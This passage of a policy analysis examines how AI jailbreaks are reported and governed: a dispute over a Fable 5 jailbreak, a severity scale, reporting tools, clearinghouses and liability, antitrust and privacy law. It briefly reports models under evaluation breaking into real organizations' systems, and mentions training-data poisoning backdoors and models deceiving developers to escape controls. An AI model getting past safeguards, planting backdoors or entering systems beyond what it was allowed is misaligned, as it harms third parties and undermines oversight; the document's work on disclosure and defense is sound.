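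Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks were deadlocked by Tuesday. On June 18, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a joint framework for judging future jailbreaks. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with its new classifier.

#### How serious the finding was

Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. It reported that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest in Anthropic's range.

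Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. This would explain why Fable 5 blocked a seemingly ordinary task. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic says Amazon's method got some requests within this margin past the classifiers, but did not give access to the dangerous abilities the margin is meant to protect.

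Moussouris, who read the report at Anthropic's request, agreed. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of question defenders normally ask, and that the government's response was out of line with the findings. Anthropic was not paying her, according to Willison (2026), but it chose whom to show the report to.

The administration was more concerned with the model than with this output. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none of them passed the bar Mythos had set. On this view, a gap in Fable 5's safeguards was alarming even if it had let through only routine work so far, because nobody knew what else it might let through. Officials also disliked Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access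 instead of dismissing it as isolated.

Anthropic has the better argument about Amazon's finding itself. Banning Fable 5 couldn't keep that help from attackers because many other models offered it. For the same reason, the new classifier probably added little protection against this kind of request, and it blocked harmless coding work more often. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But AISI's success against Fable 5 suggests that officials were right to worry about what else could get past the safeguards.

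#### Lessons for would-be reporters

Amazon told the developer first, as coordinated disclosure requires. But there was no agreed embargo or shared measure of severity, and the model was offline about a day after Jassy's first call to officials. If a researcher alerts a government as well as the developer, the government may act before there is a fix.

Who makes the report also matters. Jassy could reach the Treasury secretary the same day about a finding that other models could reproduce, while Barton-Cooper, whose finding was far more dangerous, received only an automated reply from xAI.

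Written evidence would have helped. When Anthropic took the models down, it said it had seen only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, so Amazon's early notice may not have included the full report. People who report flaws can avoid some of these problems by recording exactly what the model did and running the same requests on other public models before they contact anyone. Anthropic's main defense relied on that comparison, which was made after the shutdown.

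Such large consequences can discourage honest reporting and tempt some people to report dishonestly. An Amazon engineer said employees there joked that the company had "snitched". A competitor could exaggerate a minor jailbreak to try to get a rival's model banned, and officials without a common scale for severity would struggle to recognize the exaggeration.

Anthropic has since promised to notify the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them. It is also setting up a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

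### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The five levels are informational (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) and critical (4), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

Graders score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the results:

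| Axis | Scores low when | Scores high when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
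| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter has kept it secret | It is already public |

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets CJS-0, whatever its other qualities. Otherwise the total score sets a minimum level, which graders can raise but not lower. They might raise it if no fix is expected soon, or if the model's output is alarming in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.

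#### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to record events. Attackers could use it to steal data, install ransomware or take over machines. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* estimates that 10% of digital assets were vulnerable when researchers discovered the flaw in November 2021. The flaw scored 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the software industry's standard scale.

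In Anthropic's example, someone jailbreaks an AI model to find the Log4Shell flaw. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw in December 2021, so a jailbreak then would have given attackers a new capability and would be scored as serious. Today the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it, so jailbreaking a current model to find it adds no capability and is scored CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing. Log4Shell's CVSS score is still 10, because CVSS measures the severity of the flaw, not what an attacker gains from a particular way of finding it.

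#### Problems with the scale

Under this rule, Amazon's finding would probably also have been rated CJS-0, since other models could do the same work. The standard, which Anthropic helped write, therefore supports Anthropic's side of the June dispute. Still, comparing a jailbreak with the alternatives is the most sensible way to estimate its harm. The example also shows why a score without a date is misleading.

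But the rule creates awkward incentives. If graders count competitors' models as existing tools, the least protected model on the market sets the baseline. Each time a careless company released a capable model, jailbreaks of careful companies' models would look less severe. A developer could also get a lower severity score by grading a report late, after other models had caught up.

A jailbreak also gets zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and the full score if the reporter posts it on X. This is a fair measure of the immediate danger, but it makes a responsible reporter's finding look less severe than a reckless one's. Companies that tie bounties to the scale should leave out discoverability when calculating payments.

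The score also depends on what the reporter tried. A cautious researcher might stop after getting a model to do something mild, and the capability gain would then be scored as zero even if the same method could produce something much worse. Scoring stops at zero, so graders would not have to examine how broadly the method works. That breadth was the administration's worry about Fable 5, and the scale leaves it to the graders' discretion.

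Resilient Cyber also criticizes severity scores for leaving out context, based on two decades of experience with CVSS. A jailbreak would get the same score whether it affected a customer service chatbot or an AI agent that controls a company's production systems. The US government used CVSS scores for years to set patching deadlines, then replaced them with a method that considers how each flaw affects a particular organization. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS score alone was no better than choosing at random.

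It also argues that the companies whose models are at issue shouldn't own the standard, and that a body such as OWASP would be a better owner. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes security guidance and is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The author is a founding member of the scoring system project, but the argument about ownership doesn't depend on that.

The Frontier Model Forum has since taken up the idea. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that in November the forum proposed a rating system modeled on CVSS. It considers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's four axes. The forum includes Meta and OpenAI as well as the four members that had worked on the earlier draft. If all six use one scale, a researcher could no longer get a top rating from one developer and a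 dismissal from another for the same jailbreak. But SpaceXAI would still not be included, and the developers would still be grading reports about their own models.

### FLARE-AI and the problem of many forms

A shared scale would not help a finder who doesn't know where to send a report. Researchers several times asked Longpre and colleagues where to report a flaw that affected more than one developer, and were often told to fill in several forms. Someone who wanted to notify Anthropic, Google, OpenAI's security program and CERT/CC would have to answer 30 or 31 required questions across four forms. Many of the questions cover the same information in different words.

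FLARE-AI, which a group of researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released in July 2026, replaces these with one form that has six required fields. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on three companies' models:

1. The form asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.
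2. The answers determine the later questions. If the flaw has not harmed anyone but an attacker could use it, the researcher gets questions about malicious use.
3. The researcher names the affected models, and can add details such as the version and whether they used a website, an API or another company's product. Developers said they needed this to reproduce a flaw.
4. FLARE-AI suggests recipients, and the researcher decides which of them should get the report. It then sends them copies in a format that their software can read.

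The question about child sexual abuse material protects the reporter, because even possessing such material as evidence can be a crime. Anyone who answers yes gets directions to the right authorities and can't send the material through the form. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave any guidance on this.

FLARE-AI doesn't store reports on its servers, so there is no central collection of unfixed jailbreaks for an attacker to steal. Researchers can also download the finished report and send it themselves. But the dozens of possible recipients include incident databases that exist to inform the public. These databases are useful for reporting a flaw that has already been in the news, but sending them a jailbreak that still works is dangerous, so researchers need to choose recipients carefully.

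Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Several organizations committed to connecting their systems to FLARE-AI. Researchers have tested early versions by refiling flaws they had already found, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. It also can't make a company read the reports it receives. If someone used FLARE-AI to report that Gemini had given weapon instructions, Google would get the report in a better format, but it would still be outside the scope of Google's vulnerability program.

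### Clearinghouses

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a neutral clearinghouse for jailbreaks, similar to CERT/CC for software vulnerabilities. It would verify submitters' identities, accept reports year-round and grade each one against a common rubric, with outside specialists judging whether an output was dangerous. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo. After the embargo, researchers could publish with credit and collect a bounty funded by the developers.

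In June, such a body could have run Amazon's requests on other models and told both Anthropic and the Treasury that the results were ordinary. Officials might have imposed the controls anyway, because they were worried about what the model could do if its safeguards failed more seriously. But they would have had a technical judgment from someone other than Anthropic or one of its investors.

CERT/CC has influence over software companies because it can publish an advisory even if a company does nothing. A jailbreak clearinghouse couldn't safely publish a working method, particularly if the company had ignored the report and the jailbreak still worked. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest publishing statistics instead, such as how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the company took to fix them. These statistics could embarrass a slow company without helping attackers,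 and a clearinghouse could count unanswered reports even for companies that refused to join.

The proposed clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for many models at once, so a single break-in could expose them all. Graders would be hard to find, because few people can judge whether an answer about a pathogen would help someone make a weapon, and many of the people who can do this already work for governments or developers. Developers would also pay for the bounties, which would give them some influence over a body that grades their mistakes. Gleave's own organization could be a natural candidate for some of the work.

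The June 2 US executive order that called for tests of models' hacking abilities also established a government clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, run jointly by several agencies. Anthropic has promised to take part, but it lists this separately from its promise to notify officials about jailbreaks. This suggests that the clearinghouse is for flaws in ordinary software, like the thousands that Glasswing partners have found. If so, it would cover a vulnerability that a jailbroken model discovered, but might not cover the jailbreak itself.

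A government body can reach officials quickly and bring in classified expertise. But foreign researchers and companies may hesitate to report unpatched flaws to it. US policy, which Anthropic quotes, is that disclosing a new vulnerability is in the national interest "in the vast majority of cases". In the remaining cases, the government can keep the flaw for its own use.

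## Liability, antitrust and privacy law

A developer's lawyers can stop an exchange of information that its safety staff want. The lawyers worry that a record of a flaw will help someone sue, that talking to competitors will look like collusion, and that passing on users' conversations will break privacy law. Outside testers fear that the developer will treat them as hackers.

### When a flaw report becomes evidence

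Suppose a researcher tells a developer in March that a particular prompt gets bomb-making instructions out of its model. The developer logs the report, marks it low priority and does nothing. In June someone uses the prompt to build a bomb that kills people. To win a negligence suit, the victims generally have to show that the developer could have foreseen the harm and didn't take reasonable care. They can use the log to show when the developer learned of the problem. They may also seek punitive damages, arguing that the developer consciously ignored the danger.

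Plaintiffs already cite developers' safety monitoring in lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that the company's monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. Lawyers could use a logged jailbreak in much the same way. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a record of a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence", and that developers might therefore avoid creating one.

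Ignoring reports of flaws is a poor defense. The researcher keeps a copy of the email, and a jury may think worse of a company that never answered it than of one that tried to fix the flaw and failed. US Federal Rule of Evidence 407 also gives companies some reason to act, because plaintiffs can't use a later repair to prove negligence. They can still use the report that prompted it.

Some companies have looked for broader protection. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI. Anthropic lobbied against it, and OpenAI later walked back its support. A limit on liability would make companies less afraid of keeping records, but it would also weaken their incentive to prevent the harm.

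A 2005 US law takes a narrower approach in medicine. Hospitals can send reports of their mistakes to patient safety organizations, and plaintiffs generally can't use those reports in court, though they can still get the patient's medical records. A similar law for AI could protect whatever a developer writes for a jailbreak clearinghouse, while leaving its logs and the researcher's original email available to victims. Victims would keep any evidence they would otherwise have had, unless developers moved their ordinary record-keeping into the protected channel.

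### What the 2015 Act protects

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to calm fears like these about cyberattacks. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, a company can share a "cyber threat indicator" or a defensive measure with any other company or with the government. It must do so for a cybersecurity purpose, but it can do so "notwithstanding any other provision of law", which makes the Act much stronger than an ordinary safe harbor. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* adds immunity from lawsuits:

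| What a company fears | What the Act does | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A lawsuit over sharing | Courts must promptly dismiss it | A lawsuit over the flaw itself, or over the harm it caused |
| An antitrust case | Exchanging indicators between companies is not a violation | Exchanges that don't help against a cybersecurity threat |
| Punishment by a regulator | Governments can't use indicators that companies send to the federal government to regulate their lawful activities | Agencies can still use them when they write cybersecurity rules |
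| Public disclosure | Freedom of information laws don't apply | Leaks |

The company has to remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that recent inspector general reviews found no personal information shared in violation of the Act. Recipients must also obey lawful limits the sender puts on the material. This gives some legal force to labels like those of the Traffic Light Protocol, which otherwise depend on contracts and trust.

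The Act does not require anyone to share anything or to act on a warning. A developer that ignored a warning would not break the Act, but victims could still sue it for negligence.

These protections have become unreliable. The Act expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress took six weeks to revive it. It lapsed again at the end of January 2026 and was revived in early February, according to CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026). That extension ran to September 30, 2026. A stopgap funding bill then extended the Act to December 11, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

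If Congress does nothing by then, the Act will lapse for a third time. The House version of the annual defense bill would renew it for ten years, but the Senate version would not, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, won't support a long extension without curbs on the agency CISA, whose past practices he says threaten free speech. On November 1, 35 business groups asked the negotiators for the ten-year version. A vendor and a developer can't plan a three-year agreement around a law that Congress renews for a few months at a time.

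### Whether misuse data counts as a "cyber threat indicator"

The Act doesn't specifically address AI. According to CISA's *JCDC AI Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), the Act covers AI-related information only when it also qualifies as an indicator or a defensive measure. Coverage therefore depends on how the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) defines those terms.

Indicators include information needed to describe or identify a security vulnerability or a method of defeating a security control. A security control protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or the information in it. An action that only violates consumer terms of service is not a "cybersecurity threat".

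These definitions fit some misuse data much better than others:

| What a developer might share | Is it an indicator? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing emails that a gang sent to nurses | Yes | They trick people with legitimate access into letting attackers in |
| The gang's account name and payment card | Perhaps | They may count as another "attribute" of the threat, but only if no other law forbids disclosing them |
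| A method of extracting a model's hidden reasoning | Probably | It defeats a control that keeps information confidential |
| Text planted to poison training data | Unclear | It corrupts a model, but the attacker may only have posted it on a public website |
| A jailbreak that produces working attack code | Unclear | The code threatens other people's computers, while the developer's own system runs normally |
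| A jailbreak that produces instructions for growing a pathogen | Probably not | The danger is to people, not to an information system |

A developer's lawyer could argue that a safety classifier is a security control, and that any jailbreak is therefore a method of defeating one. The argument is weak for biological weapons, because a classifier that blocks answers about them doesn't protect a computer or its data. The sender must also be acting to protect an information system, but a developer that shares conversations about pathogens is trying to prevent an outbreak.

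The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers AI misuse data that describes an attack on computers, but little other misuse data. Records of the most dangerous misuse, such as biological misuse, therefore get the least protection. The *Widespread Information Management for the Welfare of Infrastructure and Government Act*, a House bill to renew the 2015 law, would add a definition of artificial intelligence, but that would not bring biological misuse under the law unless Congress also widened the definition of a threat.

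### Antitrust

US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal regardless of justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Private parties can also sue and, if they win, collect three times their losses.

In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that lawyers had been advising companies not to share cyber threat information with competitors. The agencies announced that antitrust law does not and should not prevent genuine sharing of this information. They reasoned that threat information is usually technical, such as a malware signature, and very different from prices or business plans.

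This reasoning should extend to most jailbreaks, which are just as technical, but the statement covers only cyber threats. The reasoning is harder to apply to poisoning attacks. *AI Integrity* cites research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models of very different sizes. A developer that found such documents would want to tell its rivals where they came from and how they got past its filters, but that would reveal what it trains on, which is the kind of secret competitors aren't supposed to share.

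Agreements on safety limits are the riskiest. If three developers agree not to release models above some level of ability until they have better safeguards, they are agreeing to sell less, and a court might treat the agreement as automatically illegal. Public safety arguments have not helped much in the past. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The question is now a practical one, since Anthropic has said, as quoted in Lawfare, that it expects it would slow down or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

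Schnabel and Crane's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Just Security, August 2026) describes how antitrust uncertainty affects companies. Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. The companies' joint work on distillation is therefore more limited than the announcements suggested. Smaller developers and vendors have fewer lawyers and may not ask whether the law allows them to share information.

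The FTC and the Justice Department have since made the law less clear. In late 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000, and in 2026 they asked the public what should replace them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, and several other groups asked in their replies for guidance on AI safety. As of August, the agencies had not issued any. A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a particular plan, but this often takes months.

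#### The proposed exemption

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill on July 23, 2026, with a companion in the House. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt two activities from antitrust law:

1. Organizations could share information or assistance about a covered AI risk.
2. They could agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI, if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction.

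The covered risks include theft or distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security, help with weapons of mass destruction or offensive cyber weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and loss of human control over an AI system. A company that used the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing such a risk. Recipients would need internal controls to prevent other uses of the information. The bill applies to any two non-federal organizations, so it would cover safety vendors as well as developers.

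Schnabel and Crane support the bill, which they helped draft. They argue that agency guidance would not be enough, since it can't stop private lawsuits or state-law claims. The 2015 Act is a good precedent for their argument, because Congress passed it only 20 months after the 2014 statement, when companies were still hesitant.

The bill's protection for delays is easier to abuse than its protection for sharing. The bill states that the protection for sharing doesn't permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts, but it attaches no such list to the protection for delays. The companies would only have to notify the Justice Department, not wait for its approval, and the notice would be secret. Three market leaders could hold back cheaper models for six months in the name of safety without their customers ever learning of the agreement. The Justice Department could sue to stop them if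 it had the staff and expertise to see that the safety argument was false.

The bill may give too little protection to companies that want to share information honestly. The 2015 Act requires courts to promptly dismiss lawsuits over sharing, whereas the bill's exemption is a defense that a company would have to prove after being sued. The company would also have to show that any other purpose accounted for only an insubstantial part of its conduct. Distillation costs American developers revenue, so a rival's lawyer could easily find a commercial motive for fighting it.

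It's also unclear how much antitrust law limits sharing. Schnabel and Crane accept that some sharing of information about AI risks is presumably legal already, and that competition and personal rivalries also discourage companies from cooperating. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, quoted by Senator Banks's office (2026), supports the bill partly because companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent". If he is right, the bill could be useful even without changing much about what is legal.

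The bill would not address privacy law or non-disclosure agreements, and it does not cover ordinary crime, so developers that shared information about a gang that phishes nurses would probably have to rely on the 2015 Act. Congress could avoid the most serious objection by passing the part on sharing without the part on delays. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), a page that tracks the Senate bill, lists no action on it since its introduction.

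### Passing users' conversations to outsiders

The U.S. Stored Communications Act generally bars companies that carry or store messages for the public from disclosing the contents. Exceptions include disclosure with the user's consent and disclosure to protect the company's own rights or property. It's unclear whether the law covers chatbots, because their users write to a machine, not another person.

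The same law puts fewer limits on sharing account records. A company can give them to private organizations, but it needs a specific legal ground to give them to a US government body. So a developer could send a gang's payment details to a safeguard builder more easily than to CAISI, even though CAISI may be better placed to pass them to the police. If the details qualified as a cyber threat indicator, the 2015 Act could override this restriction.

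Developers also have to follow their own privacy policies, because the FTC can treat a breach as deception. If a policy allows sharing only with service providers, sending conversations to an independent evaluator could breach it. The simplest remedy is to change the policy before any sharing starts and tell users plainly that vetted outsiders may read conversations that safety systems flag.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. A developer would probably rely on "legitimate interests", which requires showing that it has a real interest in sharing the data, that the sharing is necessary, and that users' rights don't outweigh that interest. The regulation mentions preventing fraud and securing networks as legitimate interests, which helps justify sharing data about phishing and hacking. Fines can reach €20 million or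 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The GDPR has much stricter rules for two kinds of data. Companies can use data that reveals a person's health, religion or politics, as conversations often do, only under narrow exceptions. Data about criminal offenses is restricted to official authorities and to cases that a law specifically authorizes. A shared list of suspected bomb-makers or fraudsters could fall under this second rule, and the people on it may never have been charged with anything.

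A vendor can avoid some of these problems by working as the developer's "processor", handling data only under a contract and on the developer's instructions. This would suit a biosecurity group that labels flagged conversations to help the developer train a better classifier. A processor can't use the data for its own research, so an independent evaluator that wants to choose its own questions needs its own legal basis for using the data.

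Removing names from shared data may reduce a company's privacy obligations, but it doesn't eliminate them. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on comments that an EU body had passed to the consulting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names. It held that such comments might not be personal data for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying the writers. The EU body still had to inform the writers about who would receive their data. Prompts can also identify their writers even without names, as AOL's search queries did.

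Running a vendor's questions on the developer's own servers avoids most of the privacy problems, since no conversation leaves the company, but analyzing the conversations for a new purpose still needs a legal basis in Europe.

### Testers and hacking laws

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. Companies can also sue under it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't exceed their authorized access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. A researcher with an ordinary account who types jailbreak prompts therefore probably isn't committing a crime, even if the terms of service forbid it. But the court left open whether a contract can make part of a computer off limits, and it is unclear how a judge would treat a researcher who tricks a safety classifier.

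Since 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or private companies, so a developer could still sue a tester for breach of contract or close the tester's account.

Company safe harbors fill part of this gap. The developer promises to treat good-faith research as authorized and not to sue over it. This promise usually covers only what the company's bug program covers, so it may not protect jailbreak research if the program excludes jailbreaks. In March 2024, more than 100 researchers and others signed an open letter asking developers for legal protection and a promise not to suspend the accounts of good-faith testers. The promise about accounts may matter more day to day, since a lawsuit is unlikely but a ban can end a project.

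The EU's code of practice goes further for evaluators that a developer has accepted to test a released model. Companies that sign it promise no legal or technical retaliation, provided that the evaluators:

- don't deliberately disrupt the service or misuse confidential user data;
- don't use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public;
- don't use their findings as threats;
- follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't hold up publication for more than 30 business days.

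The last condition is better for researchers than either of the bounty agreements for weapons-related jailbreaks, which have no end date. But it does not help a researcher who finds a jailbreak without having applied to anyone.

### Who pays when a test harms someone else

A developer can waive legal claims over an attack on its own systems, but not over one on somebody else's. This became a practical problem in 2026, when models under evaluation reached the live systems of real organizations. During OpenAI's own evaluations, its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's three incidents involved an outside evaluator, Irregular, and each company may have thought the other had checked that the test systems were offline.

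The hacking law requires intentional access, so it is a poor fit for accidents in which a company believed its model was attacking a simulation and didn't intend to enter a real network. A victim would more likely sue for negligence and argue that a careful tester would have cut the connection or noticed the traffic. Many US courts limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, so a victim whose only loss was the cost of paying its staff to clean up might recover little.

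Suppose a victim wins $10 million, and the court puts 70% of the fault on the developer and 30% on the evaluator. The developer can easily pay its $7 million. The evaluator owes $3 million, which is six times its fee if it charged $500,000 for the test. In some states, the victim could collect the whole $10 million from either of them.

A small evaluator should refuse to run dangerous tests without an indemnity, which is a promise by the developer to cover claims arising from the tests. The developer has the money, chose to build the model, and knows most about what it might do. But an indemnity for everything would give the evaluator less reason to be careful, so the contract could exclude gross negligence. The contract should also specify who isolates the test systems and who checks the isolation before each run, because an indemnity does not prevent accidents.

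### Duties to report

Several governments now require developers to report serious incidents, which affects what companies are willing to tell each other voluntarily:

| | California | New York | EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | AI Act, with details in the code of practice |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
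| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

California's duty has a high threshold. It covers deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights or the developer loses control of the model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out that behavior. Anthropic's three incidents involved no reported injuries, so they probably fell below the threshold.

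The European code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and a break-in at another company might qualify. However, the AI Act largely exempts testing before a model reaches the market, so a developer could argue that the Act does not cover an accident with an unreleased model.

A warning from a vendor can start the countdown to an incident-reporting deadline. California gives developers 15 days from when they discover an incident, and a written report from an evaluator is good evidence of that date. A cautious lawyer might therefore ask evaluators to give early findings by phone. Lawmakers could make this less tempting by clarifying that a preliminary warning starts the countdown only once the developer has had a few days to check it.

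Voluntary AI reports also lack the protection that the 2015 Act gives to cyber threat indicators. If a developer told CAISI about a near miss that was not a cyber threat, nothing in that Act would stop a regulator from using the report against the developer. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, which protects the developer's secrets but does not protect it from liability.

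These laws protect outside evaluators less than employees. SB 53 protects staff who work on safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities, but it does not protect a contractor or an evaluator bound by a non-disclosure agreement. The law also requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical incidents from members of the public. An evaluator could use that channel, but would first have to check whether its contract allowed it.

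## Which structure suits which kind of information

An evaluator's contract usually determines who learns about a dangerous finding, but antivirus companies, banks and software makers have built other structures for sharing information. The best choice depends on what people want to share. A structure that works well for jailbreak reports may work badly for sharing an unreleased model.

### Five structures

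Many real bodies mix these structures, which differ mainly in who decides where information goes:

| Structure | How it works | Who decides where information goes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-party contract | A developer and one outsider agree on what each will share and keep secret | Usually the developer | METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Members' club | Companies choose their fellow members and share with each other directly | Each member, for its own information | Frontier Model Forum |
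| Staffed sector center | The center's analysts check members' reports and pass them on, often without names | The source sets limits, and the staff do the rest | FS-ISAC |
| Neutral clearinghouse | Anyone can report a flaw, and the staff check it and tell everyone affected | The clearinghouse | CERT/CC, for software |
| Government intermediary | An agency collects information and passes it on | The agency | CISA's automated feed |

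### Five tests

The choice of structure depends on how much damage a leak would do, how fast the information has to travel, how many recipients can act on it, whether they can give something back, and how much personal data it contains.

Sharing information with more people can let more of them act on it, but it also raises the risk of a damaging leak. Adding a recipient is worthwhile if the harm they can prevent is greater than their chance of leaking the information multiplied by the damage a leak would do.

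Suppose a jailbreak would cause $100 million of harm if it leaked before a fix, and each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking it. Each extra recipient then adds $1 million of expected harm. A developer that could prevent $20 million of harm by fixing its own model should get the report, but a bank that uses the model and can't fix it should not. The address of a phishing server is different, because a gang that learns of the leak just rents another. If the gang's switch costs defenders $10,000, each recipient adds only $100 of expected harm, and almost any bank that might block the address should have it.

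The three kinds of information that developers and vendors exchange do very differently on the five tests:

| Test | Access to an unreleased model | Misuse data | Flaw reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Damage from a leak | High, especially for a helpful-only version | Low for a description of a method, high for real conversations | Very high until the fix |
| Speed needed | Weeks, but all before release | Hours for account details, months for methods | Days |
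| Who can act | The developer | Every company with users of its own, and safeguard builders | The developers of affected models |
| What recipients can give back | Test results | Similar data from developers, labels or tools from vendors | Payment and credit, but rarely another flaw |
| Personal data | Almost none | A great deal | Almost none |

Here is how well each structure fits:

| Structure | Model access | Misuse data | Flaw reports |
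| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-party contract | Best, because few people can leak and the tester repays the developer with results | Best for conversations, which can stay on the developer's servers | Poor, because other affected developers may never hear |
| Members' club | Poor, because the members are rivals | Good for account details, but leaves out most vendors | Fair, because it works only if the member that hears first passes the report on |
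| Staffed sector center | Poor, because it adds people who can't act | Best for account details and methods, because analysts can connect reports | Fair, because most members can't fix a model |
| Neutral clearinghouse | Poor, though it could keep a public list of tests that have begun | Poor, because it would pool personal data from every developer | Best, because anyone can report and all affected developers hear together |
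| Government intermediary | Good for classified subjects, as a second tester | Good for the rare cases that involve weapons | Fair, because an agency may act before there is a fix, or keep the flaw |

Using a contract for model access is the least controversial of these choices, but the contract that keeps the model secret also lets the developer control what the tester publishes. If a pooled fund chose and paid the tester, the contract would only have to cover access and secrecy.

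The choice between a staffed center and a members' club is closer for account details. A staffed center protects its sources partly by having many members, and a center for six frontier developers would be too small for that. A member that received an anonymous report would know it came from one of five companies, and the details of the attack would often reveal which one. A center for AI would therefore need other members, such as cloud companies, safeguard builders and firms that run popular AI apps. Until it has them, a members' club may work nearly as well for account details, since members of the center could often identify the source anyway.

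### A jailbreak that works on three developers' models

Suppose a vendor with ten employees is testing developer A's model under a contract like the one OpenAI has published. It finds a universal jailbreak that gets the model to give instructions for growing a pathogen. The jailbreak would also work on the models of developers B and C. Of the three developers, only A and B belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

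The vendor can't easily check B's and C's models itself, because its contract may treat the method as A's secret. What happens next depends on the structure. The days in this table are guesses, but the order in which people hear is not:

| Structure | Who learns, and when | Who can suppress it | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-party contract | A on Monday, and B and C only if A allows it | A | A, through the vendor's fee |
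| Members' club | A on Monday, B later that week if A chooses to share, C never | A | A pays the vendor, and members' dues run the club |
| Staffed sector center | A on Monday, and B and C on Wednesday if they are members and someone reports it | A, unless vendors can submit reports too | A pays the vendor, and members' dues pay the analysts |
| Neutral clearinghouse | The clearinghouse on Monday, and A, B and C together on Wednesday | No developer, but the clearinghouse could grade it too low | All three developers, through a bounty |
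| Government intermediary | The agency on Monday, and the developers when it decides to tell them | The agency | Taxpayers, and the vendor may get nothing |

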